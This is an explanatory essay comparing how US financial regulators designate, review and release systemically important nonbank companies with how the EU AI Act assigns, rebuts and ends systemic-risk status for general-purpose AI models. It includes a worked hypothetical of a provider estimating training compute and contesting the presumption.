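# Contesting, reviewing and ending the designation of systemic-risk AI models

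## What designation means and the ways it can end

Designation is a regulator's decision that a named company or AI model poses systemic risk and must meet extra duties. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that trouble at one firm spreads until it damages the financial system and the wider economy. The United States set up a procedure for designating financial companies after the 2008 financial crisis. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has given a comparable status to the most capable AI models. The two regimes differ considerably in how a designation ends.

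The case for singling out a few firms is that their failure can hurt people who never dealt with them. An insurer's ordinary supervisor looks after the insurer's policyholders. If the insurer is large and owes money to enough banks, its collapse also hurts outsiders, and nobody involved has much reason to consider that harm beforehand. Congress also wanted the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the American procedure, to end investors' expectation that the government would cover their losses when a big company failed, according to a March 2026 proposal in the Federal Register (2026). The European Commission reasons similarly about AI in its *General FAQ*, where it argues that makers of general-purpose models have a particular responsibility because other companies build those models into many of their own products.

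### A designated company in the United States

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Dodd-Frank Act created, makes the decision. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other voting members are the heads of the federal financial regulators and one independent insurance expert. The Council can designate nonbank financial companies. These are companies that engage mainly in financial activities, excluding bank holding companies and a few other regulated types. The companies it has designated are insurers and one industrial group's lending arm.

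Designation takes the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, and the chair must be among them. A Treasury Secretary can therefore block any designation alone. The Council must also find that the company meets one of two legal standards:

- material financial distress at the company could pose a threat to US financial stability; or
- the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose such a threat.

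Under the first standard, a healthy company can qualify for designation because the finding concerns the damage its distress could do. Whether the Council must also estimate how likely that distress is has been disputed for a decade, and the Council has reversed its guidance more than once. It has also revisited the meaning of "threat". In its 2023 framework, the Council interpreted the word to cover events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The March 2026 proposal would raise the threshold to an impairment sufficient to inflict severe damage on the broader economy. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's July 15 meeting, the members were still working toward a final version.

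When the Council made its designations in 2013 and 2014, it relied on three channels to analyze how distress at one company could spread to others. The first is exposure, where lenders, trading partners and investors lose money that the company owes them. The second is asset liquidation, where a company that needs cash quickly sells its holdings, prices fall, and other firms that own the same assets take losses even if they had no dealings with the seller. The third is the loss of a critical function or service, where the company stops providing something its customers need and no competitor can replace it soon enough at a similar price. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the current list has a fourth channel, contagion, where a loss of confidence spreads from one firm to others.

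The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises a designated company and holds it to "prudential standards", rules meant to keep it from failing or to limit the damage if it does. For GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, that meant higher requirements for capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash or assets that sell quickly), according to American Banker's *GE Capital No Longer a Systemic Threat*. Designated companies also face stress tests, capital planning and regular examinations. The Federal Reserve tailors the standards to the company only after the designation, so the Council votes without knowing exactly what burden it is imposing.

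### A systemic-risk model in the European Union

The AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, which *Article 55* reproduces alongside the duties. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears.

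*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, sets out two ways a model can acquire the status. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps. This presumption takes effect without an official decision. The provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding this threshold or of learning that it will.

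The other way is a decision by the Commission, which is designation in the strict sense. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, and it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider. Prighter's *Annex XIII* starts with the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Further criteria in the Commission's own account of the rules include evaluations of what the model can do, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. This route exists for models that the compute threshold misses. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes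 individual decisions as a complement to the threshold and calls for an overall assessment of the criteria.

The Commission's FAQ calls the first route the "compute threshold condition", a convenient but slightly misleading label. In the article, the condition is high-impact capabilities, and compute only raises a presumption that a model has them. If compute were the condition, a provider above 10^25 FLOP could dispute only the compute calculation.

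The duties are the same whichever way a model got there. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

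Providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice, or they can use another method if they convince the Commission that it is adequate. Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but they lose that exemption when a model has systemic-risk status.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out three dates for these duties. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on August 2, 2026, so it had no power to punish a breach during the first year. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

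### The four American cases

The American record is longer but has few cases. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has designated four nonbank companies, none of them since 2014, and all four designations have since ended. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had identified no company for designation.

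The starting dates below come from Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017), and the dates of the Council's three rescissions come from Sullivan & Cromwell. The two stages of MetLife's exit come from EY (2017) and Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases 'Too-Big-to-Fail' Label on Prudential* (2018).

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG (insurer) | July 8, 2013 | September 29, 2017 | The Council voted to rescind |
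| GE Capital (lender) | July 8, 2013 | June 28, 2016 | The Council voted to rescind after the company had sold most of its financial assets |
| Prudential (insurer) | September 19, 2013 | October 16, 2018 | The Council voted to rescind after Treasury had signalled a change in the process |
| MetLife (insurer) | December 18, 2014 | March 2016; formally January 2018 | A federal court struck the designation down, and the Council later dropped its appeal |

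Rescission, or de-designation, is the regulator's own decision to end the status. Three of the four companies lost their designation this way, but the reasons for the votes were rather different.

### Ways out

GE Capital restructured, shrinking and simplifying until the Council agreed that its distress would no longer threaten the financial system. In the U.S. Treasury announcement of the company's release from designation, Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, called designation "a two-way process". The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, described the restructuring as "radical surgery" and wondered whether another company would have to go as far, which could not be determined from one case. Restructuring does not end a designation by itself, since the Council still has to review the result and vote.

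The Council must reevaluate every designation at least once a year, whether or not anything has changed, and the review may well leave the designation in place. In the summer of 2014, the members reviewed the designations of AIG and GE Capital and renewed both, as Insurance Journal's *AIG, GE Capital Systemic Risk Designations Renewed* (2014) reported.

A designation can also end because of a change in policy. The law and the company may both stay the same while officials come to interpret the law differently. Prudential is the disputed example. Braun (2021) notes that its release was the last of the four and followed the Treasury's announcement that it would change how designations work. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, said instead that a detailed analysis had found no significant risk that the company could threaten financial stability. The order of events does not establish which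 of these led to the release. Both may have, since a new policy usually changes what officials count as a significant risk.

MetLife challenged its designation in court and won because of flaws in the Council's reasoning. Such a ruling can end a designation even if no one has shown that the company is harmless.

EU law provides two further ways to avoid or end the designation. The first is rebuttal, in which a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold may present arguments and evidence that this particular model does not pose systemic risk. The provider submits these with its first notification, so a successful rebuttal prevents the status from being confirmed. The second is review on request. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets a provider request a review after the Commission has designated its model by decision. The provider must give new reasons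 and wait at least six months. Even then, the Commission "may" reassess but does not have to, and it has no duty to review on a schedule.

The remaining way for a designation to end is through regular recalculation, an approach taken from international banking. The Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and has it recalculated every year from new data. A bank whose score has fallen far enough can come off the list without asking to be removed.

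These exits overlap in practice, but they differ in what happens if no one acts. Under automatic recalculation, a designation continues only if the criteria are met again each year. Under review on request, an AI model stays designated until the Commission accepts its provider's case for ending the designation. FSOC's yearly review falls between the two, because the Council must reconsider each designation, but the designation stands unless the Council votes to end it.

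### Two ways to get it wrong

A regulator deciding whether to end a designation can err by keeping it on a harmless company or model, or by removing it from a dangerous one.

Keeping a harmless company or model designated costs money every year. A designated insurer pays for extra capital, stress tests and examiners, while its undesignated competitors sell the same products without those expenses. Sullivan & Cromwell traces this complaint back to the Council's 2012 guidance. An AI provider keeps paying for evaluations, incident reporting and security that the model may not need. A company that cannot shed the designation by becoming safer also has less reason to become safer.

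Releasing a dangerous company from designation does no harm at first, and may never do any. Critics think FSOC made this mistake with Prudential. *The Last SIFI*, an article in the *Stanford Law Review*, calls the company's deregulation "unwise and illegal" in its subtitle (a SIFI, or "systemically important financial institution", is the industry's term for a designated company). The economics blog Money and Banking argued that the Treasury and FSOC had also made any future designation highly unlikely, which weakened the deterrent that kept other nonbanks from growing into the same kind of threat. That seems right about the incentives, though it is hard to know how many companies had held back for fear of designation.

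Wrongly designating a company and wrongly releasing one leave very different evidence. Companies can add up what designation costs them and send the figure to the regulator. The harm from a wrongful release doesn't show until a crisis. Even years of good health at Prudential would not prove critics of its release wrong, because the first legal standard concerns the effects its distress would have, not whether distress occurs. A regulator that relies mainly on the evidence it already has will therefore learn much more about the first mistake than the second.

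### A company can change its business

FSOC designates a company. The EU classifies a model. This sounds like a technicality, but it alters nearly every exit described above.

A company can sell a division, pay down short-term debt or leave a market and still be recognizably the company that the regulator designated. Even its legal entity can change. The GE Capital that the Council released in 2016 was a successor to the one it had designated in 2013. Restructuring works as a way out of designation because managers can change the business that made the company dangerous.

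The provider of an AI model has much less freedom to restructure than GE Capital had. The legal test counts cumulative training compute, which can go up with further training but never down, so a model that has passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the presumption stays above it permanently. Parameters and training data are nearly as fixed, since a provider that changes them substantially has arguably made a different model. The provider can still change some things, mostly in the model's surroundings, such as who may use it and which tools it can reach. Some of the Annex XIII criteria concern those things, which gives the provider a little room to restructure.

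An unchanged model can fall behind the standard for designation, because high-impact capabilities are judged relative to the most advanced models, and those keep improving. The Commission must also amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 figure as "currently under review". If the threshold rises, a model could fall below it even though its provider has done nothing to make it safer and it can still do the same harm.

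## Hearings before a US financial company is designated

A company that can restructure has good reason to do so before FSOC designates it, and the process gives it months of warning. The company can also try to persuade FSOC not to designate it, first in informal exchanges with staff and later at a formal hearing. Prudential and MetLife both asked for a hearing, but FSOC designated them both. MetLife shed its designation only after it went to court.

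### Before the proposal

The Council reviews a company in two stages. FSOC's March 2026 proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, would add one step to this procedure and leave most of the rest unchanged. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still carried the older guidance, which also has two stages.

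Stage 1 is a preliminary review based mostly on public information and what other regulators already hold. The Council notifies the company at least 60 days before voting on whether to go further. The company does not have to submit anything, but it may send in material and meet the staff doing the analysis. The staff tell the company which risks they have found so far and, if it asks, which public sources they are mainly using. If the Council votes not to go further, it informs the company in writing, though it can reopen the review later.

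The company has to do much more in Stage 2. It receives a "notice of consideration" and a request for information, which usually comes through the Office of Financial Research, the Treasury office that collects data for the Council. The request can cover the company's exposures to trading partners, funding terms and strategic plans. The company has at least 30 days to argue in writing that it should not be considered at all, and it can expect a meeting with the Council's Deputies Committee if it wants one.

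During both stages, the Council also consults the company's existing regulator and encourages that regulator to address the risk. If the regulator or the company does enough to address it, the Council may stop considering the company for designation.

Once the Council considers its evidence complete, it must tell the company. FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012), the procedural rule that still governs this part of the process, then gives the Council 180 days to propose a designation. If it misses that deadline, it must send a new notice of consideration before it can propose one. The rule does not prevent it from sending that notice the next day, so the deadline limits the wait, but a missed deadline does not clear the company.

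### From the proposal to court

A proposed designation requires the same two-thirds vote as a final one. The Council then sends the company a written notice explaining the basis for the proposal. Section 113 of the U.S. Congress's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2025 text) sets the deadlines that follow.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The company requests a hearing | 30 days after it receives the notice |
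| The hearing takes place | 30 days after the Council receives the request |
| The Council notifies the company of its final decision | 60 days after the hearing |
| The Council notifies a company that requested no hearing | 10 days after the time for requesting one runs out |
| The company sues | 30 days after it receives notice of the final decision |

A company that asks for a hearing can put off the final decision for up to 120 days after it receives the notice, compared with 40 days without a hearing. The March 2026 proposal adds that the Council may waive the deadline for holding the hearing at the company's request, since the hearing exists for the company's benefit. Before any final vote, the Council must consult the company's primary financial regulator, if it has one.

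The company can sue in the federal district where it has its home office or in Washington. The court can only dismiss the case or order the Council to rescind the designation. It may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test in American administrative law. The judge examines whether the agency reasoned properly and stayed within the law, but does not decide afresh whether the company is dangerous.

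Odd wording in the statute gives companies another reason to request a hearing. The list of notices that start the 30-day period for suing includes the notice sent after a hearing but not the notice sent to a company that never requested one. A court might well let such a company sue anyway, because the same provision opens by referring to any final determination under section 113, but a cautious lawyer would probably still request the hearing.

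### What happens at a hearing

The right to a hearing belongs to the company named in the proposal. Its subsidiaries cannot demand their own hearings, although the parent may bring a subsidiary's officer or file a statement from one. A company that misses the deadline for requesting a hearing loses the right to one.

The hearing is in writing unless the Council agrees to an oral one. Under FSOC's *Hearing Procedures for Proceedings Under Title I or Title VIII*, the company submits a memorandum with its legal and factual reasons for contesting the proposal, and it may attach affidavits, charts and data. A hearing clerk appointed by the chair can limit how much the company files. A company that also wants an oral hearing must ask for one in its original request and explain why the Council should grant it. Granting it takes a majority vote of the voting members. Members may attend the oral hearing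 in person or send a representative.

The company must submit its written case ten days before an oral hearing. At the hearing, its officers or lawyers testify or argue, and the Council's members or their representatives may question them. The company can file more material within seven days after the hearing. If it does, the 60 days for the final decision start when the Council has received all the material, which can extend the 120 days by up to a week.

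The proceedings are private. The Council keeps the company's submissions confidential, subject to public records law, and does not intend to name a company under review before the final decision. A company may disclose that it is under review, and the Council will then confirm the status of the review to anyone who asks.

The hearing differs from a trial mainly because the Council's procedures exclude discovery, the process through which each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses. The procedures also exclude the federal rules of evidence. The company sees the explanation in the notice but has no right to the analysis behind it.

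Trade groups and a law firm objected to several of these limits when the Council asked for comments, and the Council replied in a notice in the Federal Register (2013). All four commenters wanted an oral hearing for any company that requested one. The Council refused to make this a right because Congress had left the choice to the Council's "sole discretion", but said it would generally grant timely requests. The American Insurance Association wanted companies to receive copies of the materials behind a proposal and to question the staff who did the analysis. The Council refused this too, saying that the notice of the proposal sent to the company already explains its basis. That answer is rather thin, because an insurer that thinks the staff have overestimated how fast its customers would withdraw money needs to see the estimate, and the notice may contain only the conclusion.

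### What the company has to show

The rules set no formal standard of proof for a nonbank company like MetLife. The company may submit material on whether its distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. The same hearing procedures cover financial market utilities, which run systems for payments or for settling trades, but these utilities must show that substantial evidence does not support the proposal.

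When all ten voting seats are filled, a designation takes seven votes, including the chair's, so the company can block it by persuading four members or the chair alone. But by the time the hearing starts, at least seven members, including the chair, have already voted for the proposal. If that vote was unanimous, the company has to persuade four members, or the chair, to change their vote.

The company's arguments also have to fit the legal standard. Proof that an insurer is unlikely to fail will not persuade a member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council who thinks only the consequences of failure matter. Evidence about the consequences is harder to produce, because the company has to predict how other firms would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened.

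### The emergency exception

Section 1310.22 of the Council's 2012 rule lets the Council waive or change any of the notice and hearing requirements if it thinks this is necessary or appropriate to prevent or reduce a threat that the company poses.

The Council must tell the company within 24 hours of granting the waiver. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, which must take place within 15 days of the request, and the Council must decide within 30 days after the hearing. The hearing is about the waiver itself, and the company may be under Federal Reserve supervision before it takes place. "Necessary or appropriate" is loose wording for such a power. The main safeguard is the size of the required vote, which is no larger than for an ordinary designation.

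### What the MetLife hearing left unresolved

The Council heard Prudential's objections in 2013 and MetLife's in 2014, then designated both companies. MetLife sued on January 13, 2015, 26 days after its designation. The court heard argument in February 2016 and ruled on March 30, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page for *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. District judge Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation in a two-page order, more than 15 months after the Council made it.

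The ruling had two main grounds, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016). The Council had departed from its own guidance, and it had not considered costs. Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016) explains that the Council's published standards called for an assessment of how likely MetLife was to fall into distress, but the Council had made none. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016) identifies the same error. The judge also objected that the Council had predicted significant damage to the economy "but never explained how it would result", as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*. On costs, she reasoned that a regulator that ignores them cannot know whether a designation does significantly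 more harm than good. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* calls this point obvious, though Dechert's lawyers represented the Chamber of Commerce, which had filed a brief supporting MetLife.

The judge rejected MetLife's argument that it fell outside the Council's reach because it was not mainly a financial company. The two points MetLife won on were about what the Council had to establish before it could designate any company. A hearing before the Council was a poor place to settle them, because the members had to decide whether their own analysis met their own standards, and they had already voted once on the basis of that analysis. Better evidence about MetLife's finances would not have helped much if the Council considered the likelihood of distress irrelevant.

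### The Council as prosecutor and judge

The obvious criticism is that the Council proposes the designation, hears the objection and then decides. Under the current rule, in eCFR's *Council determinations regarding nonbank financial companies*, the same members vote on the proposed and final designations and cannot delegate either vote. Even a company with a good argument therefore has to persuade members to admit that they were wrong a few weeks earlier. The hearings are also exempt from the federal requirements for formal hearings on the record, which generally bar staff who investigated a case from advising on its outcome.

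Court review reduces this problem, but it comes after the designation has taken effect. Courts are also better at catching bad reasoning than wrong conclusions. If the Council had followed its guidance and weighed the costs, MetLife would have had a much weaker case, even if the Council had misjudged the danger.

The main reply is that the hearing comes late in a long process, and that a company's best chance to avoid designation comes well before it. At Stage 1, no Council member has yet voted to designate the company. The March 2026 proposal says that discussing the risks this early may let a company reduce them and so avoid designation. Prudential and MetLife had less of this opportunity because, under the 2012 guidance, the Council used three stages and collected information directly from the company only in the third. It based the first two mainly on public and regulatory sources.

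This seems a fair defense when the company accepts that it poses a threat. It does little for a company that disagrees, as MetLife did. Such a company can either change a business it considers safe early on, or wait and argue before the members who proposed the designation.

### Corrective steps within 180 days

The March 2026 proposal would add a step after the preliminary review, in which the Council intends to identify actions that the company or its regulators could take to address the potential threat. The Council generally expects them to deal with material risks within 180 days, allowing for any administrative procedures that the remedy requires. This period is separate from the 180 days in the 2012 rule, which limit how long the Council can wait to propose a designation once its evidence is complete.

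A company would benefit from knowing what the Council wants while there is still time to do it. But the Council would draw up the list at the end of Stage 1, before requiring any information from the company, so it might ask for the wrong changes or miss a risk that only the confidential data would reveal. The 180 days may also be too short for a big remedy. A company can cut its short-term borrowing in that time, but selling most of a large lending business, as GE Capital did, usually takes longer. The proposal does not specify what happens if the risk remains after the 180 days, although the Council could presumably vote to move the company to Stage 2.

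The same document would restore the assessments of costs and the likelihood of distress that the court found missing in MetLife's case. It would also give companies already designated an oral hearing once every five years.

The Council does not name the companies it reviews and then drops, so it is hard to know how often early engagement has kept a company from being designated. The July 2026 audit by the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight suggests there were few such cases, if any, between late 2019 and mid-2024. The designations committee never met in that period because, according to FSOC, it had no company to consider. The auditors listed the lack of meetings as a "matter of concern" but found no failure in how FSOC carried out its duties, since two other committees had met regularly and monitored threats. They declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate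 because the 2026 proposal was about to change it. Their one suggestion was to amend the committee's charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

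## Rebutting the EU presumption that an AI model carries systemic risk

Once a model is due to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, its provider has to make the case against systemic-risk status, whereas FSOC must itself build a case before it can designate a company. The provider must file its arguments with its notification, often before it has trained the model.

In a hypothetical example, a provider plans to train a model called Heron with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.

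### Estimating the compute

The provider should estimate Heron's compute before the main training run begins. It can use either of two methods from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For many language models, a short formula is close enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. If Heron has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, C is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

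The other method estimates training compute from the hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it expects to achieve. If it has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and it expects to achieve 40% of that speed, training Heron will take five million seconds, or about 58 days.

The total must also include fine-tuning (further training that refines or adapts the model) and the computation used to generate private synthetic data. If the provider generates 100 training samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities it passes on to Heron, a technique known as distillation. The last omission is a big one because a distilled model can be much more capable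 than you would expect from its own compute, though the Commission can still designate such a model by decision.

The Commission allows an error margin of 30%, so Heron's true training compute could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the whole range is above the threshold, disputing the calculation would not help the provider. It has to argue about what Heron can do or what harm it could cause.

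### Notifying before the model exists

The two-week notification period starts when the provider learns that Heron will cross the threshold. It learns this from its own plans, which involve booking 10,000 chips for two months. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the guidelines with an earlier working paper, notes that the final version explicitly covers notification before training is complete.

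Suppose the provider settles its plans on March 1 and starts training on April 1. It has to notify the Commission by about the middle of March. Heron passes 10^25 FLOP halfway through training, around April 30, and finishes at the end of May.

In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures, here 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it estimated the figure. The provider sends the notification through EU SEND, the platform the European Commission requires for confidential filings of this kind.

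The provider cannot test Heron yet in March, so the European Commission lets it support its arguments with forecasts of benchmark results. The provider can train several smaller models, measure how their scores rise with compute, and extend the curve to Heron's size. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, how the provider selected its data, the tools the model will use and the amount of text it can handle at once.

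Providers benefit when these forecasts are low, so the Commission has reason to be wary of them. A provider that planned to stay below the threshold but later crossed it through extra fine-tuning would be better placed to rebut the presumption, because it could test a working model.

A provider that notifies the Commission without contesting the presumption may not get another chance to contest it. Article 52(2) mentions only arguments submitted with the notification. The right to request reassessment under Article 52(5) covers models that the Commission has designated using the Annex XIII criteria, but Heron would have acquired its status through the presumption.

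### Arguing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests

The provider can argue that Heron lacks high-impact capabilities. It can also concede the capabilities and argue that Heron poses no systemic risk anyway.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 52(2) covers a model that "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement to have high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the provider would, oddly, have to admit that the presumption that its model has these capabilities is correct before it could argue at all.

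The European Commission reads the article more generously in its guidelines. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot pose systemic risk. The Commission's reading seems right, because a presumption that nobody may disprove would have the same effect as a fixed rule.

The provider bears the burden of producing evidence and has to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This standard is peculiar because calling something into question takes less than disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests the doubt has to be obvious. The phrase comes from the EU's law on large online platforms, where the Commission has had more practice applying it.

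The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Heron's provider therefore has to explain why using twice the threshold compute did not give the model frontier capabilities. It might be able to, since a text-to-video model, for instance, can use a great deal of compute without learning to write software. The Commission has not said whether it would compare such a model with the best video models or with the most advanced models of any kind, and that choice could decide whether the rebuttal succeeds.

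The law firm DLA Piper, on its blog Technology's Legal Edge, calls the criteria for rebuttal qualitative and discretionary, and thinks the Commission keeps broad leeway in deciding which models count as the most advanced. Even a provider that reads the guidelines closely can have little idea what benchmark score would be low enough to rebut the presumption.

### Arguing that a highly capable model is harmless

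A provider that concedes Heron's capabilities has far fewer arguments available. It would have to show that another part of the definition of systemic risk does not apply. For example, it might show that neither Heron's reach nor its foreseeable effects would have a significant impact on the EU market, or that harm could not spread at scale through products other companies build on it.

Offering Heron only to a few hospitals would be an obvious but weak ground for rebutting the presumption. Article 52(2) requires the absence of risk to follow from the model's "specific characteristics", and limited distribution is hardly one of them, since the provider could open Heron to everyone a month later.

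The European Commission's FAQ allows for a model that poses no systemic risk "for other reasons". Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines give an example, and a realistic one is hard to think of. A general-purpose model that matches the best ones might qualify if all its advanced capabilities were in harmless fields, but that would be rare. The word "exceptionally" also supports a narrow reading. A provider can legally make this argument but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

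### The draft decision and the file

If the Commission plans to reject the provider's arguments, it first has to send the provider a draft of the decision. This follows from Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, which gives people and companies the right to be heard before an authority decides against them, to see their file, and to have the decision explained.

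The draft may give Heron's provider its first clear account of what the Commission doubts. This stage is presumably also the best time to add test results, since the training run may have produced some by then.

Access to the file may help less than it seems. Much of it will be documents the provider submitted. The more useful material would be whatever the Commission used to judge the most advanced models, but some of that may be confidential information from Heron's competitors, and the right of access does not override their business secrets.

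The Commission has not set how long the provider has to answer the draft. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules, but they cover the Commission's evaluations of models and its proceedings for fines. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents under a confidentiality agreement. The regulation does not expressly extend any of these guarantees to a rebuttal.

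A provider could still cite two more general provisions. Article 13 of the same regulation requires the Commission to consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act. Article 94 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*) gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Those rights normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. It is unsettled whether they apply to a rebuttal, but ten working days seems a sensible minimum.

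The Commission has to give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the provider's arguments. A provider that loses can ask the EU courts to annul the decision. The guidelines would not bind the judges, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Duties while the Commission decides

Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, Heron's provider has owed the full set of duties since the model met the condition for systemic-risk status, around April 30 on this timetable. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it does so on June 30, the provider will have had to comply for two months with rules for a class of models to which the Commission agrees Heron should not belong.

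The provider could avoid this only if the Commission accepted its arguments before April 30. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the provider cannot count on a decision by then. Ignoring the duties in the meantime would be reckless, because fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is less clear how much the provider has to do in May, while Heron is still in training. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run, and it expects providers to assess risks throughout that lifecycle. But Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines of how the obligations apply during development, although the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, had promised one.

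Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider has to notify it again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or if the provider learns that the information behind it was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If Heron turned out to be far more capable than forecast in March, the provider would have to report that. It would also have to report a big improvement from later fine-tuning, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to Heron after the main training run as part of the same model. The Commission may then reverse its decision, or leave the acceptance in place and designate Heron separately under the Annex XIII criteria.

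### Why safeguards do not count

Under paragraph 40 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot use safeguards, whether in place or planned, to escape systemic-risk status. Suppose Heron could help someone make a biological weapon, but its provider has trained it to refuse and added a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The provider might reasonably claim that Heron poses little risk, but these safeguards would not be grounds for removing the status. The Commission's reason is that the model still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can count the same safeguards toward that duty.

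This position has considerable merit, because the duties exist largely to make providers build safeguards and check that they work. If a filter could free Heron from the duties, the provider would no longer have to test the filter or report serious incidents, and the Commission might not learn that someone had found a way around it. The obligation to notify again would help if the provider removed the filter, but much less if the filter stopped working when the provider was no longer testing it.

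Heron's safeguards are also only a plan in March. The Commission can compare a forecast of capability with results from smaller models, but it has little way to check whether determined users could bypass an unbuilt filter.

The legal argument for counting precautions is stronger than the guidelines suggest. The test in Article 52(2) is whether the model presents systemic *risks*, and in ordinary usage a risk depends partly on the precautions taken. Training a model to refuse also changes its parameters, so the refusals are arguably among its "specific characteristics", unlike a separate filter. The Commission excludes both without distinguishing between them. It also leaves very little room to argue that a highly capable model can be harmless, although that is the only argument the article describes.

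Another objection is that providers have less incentive to make a model safer if doing so cannot end its systemic-risk status. This seems less serious, because a provider with good safeguards has already done part of the work the duties require and so pays less to comply than a careless competitor. It must still pay for evaluation, reporting and security, which show whether the safeguards still work.

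The rule is harder to apply to training data. If the provider leaves out virology papers, Heron may never learn enough to help with a biological weapon. Developers often describe such filtering as a safety measure, which would make it a safeguard. But the Commission also lists data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, so the provider could cite the filtering as evidence that Heron lacks a dangerous ability. This second view seems better, since a user cannot prompt a model to reveal what it never learned. The argument might still not rebut the presumption, because Heron could match the best models at other things, such as finding security flaws in software.

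On balance, the Commission is right to disregard refusals and filters, because they can fail while the model's capability remains. It would help if the Commission clarified whether data filtering belongs in the same category.

### How this compares with FSOC

| | FSOC and a financial company | The Commission and Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The Council must find that the company meets a legal standard; the company answers that case | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities; the provider must cast obvious doubt on them or show that Heron poses no systemic risk |
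| Form of the hearing | In writing, or orally if the Council agrees | Arguments with the notification, then a response to a draft rejection |
| Access to the regulator's evidence | An explanation in the notice, with no right to the analysis | Access to the file, except for confidential material |
| Deadline for the decision | 60 days after the hearing | None in Article 52 |
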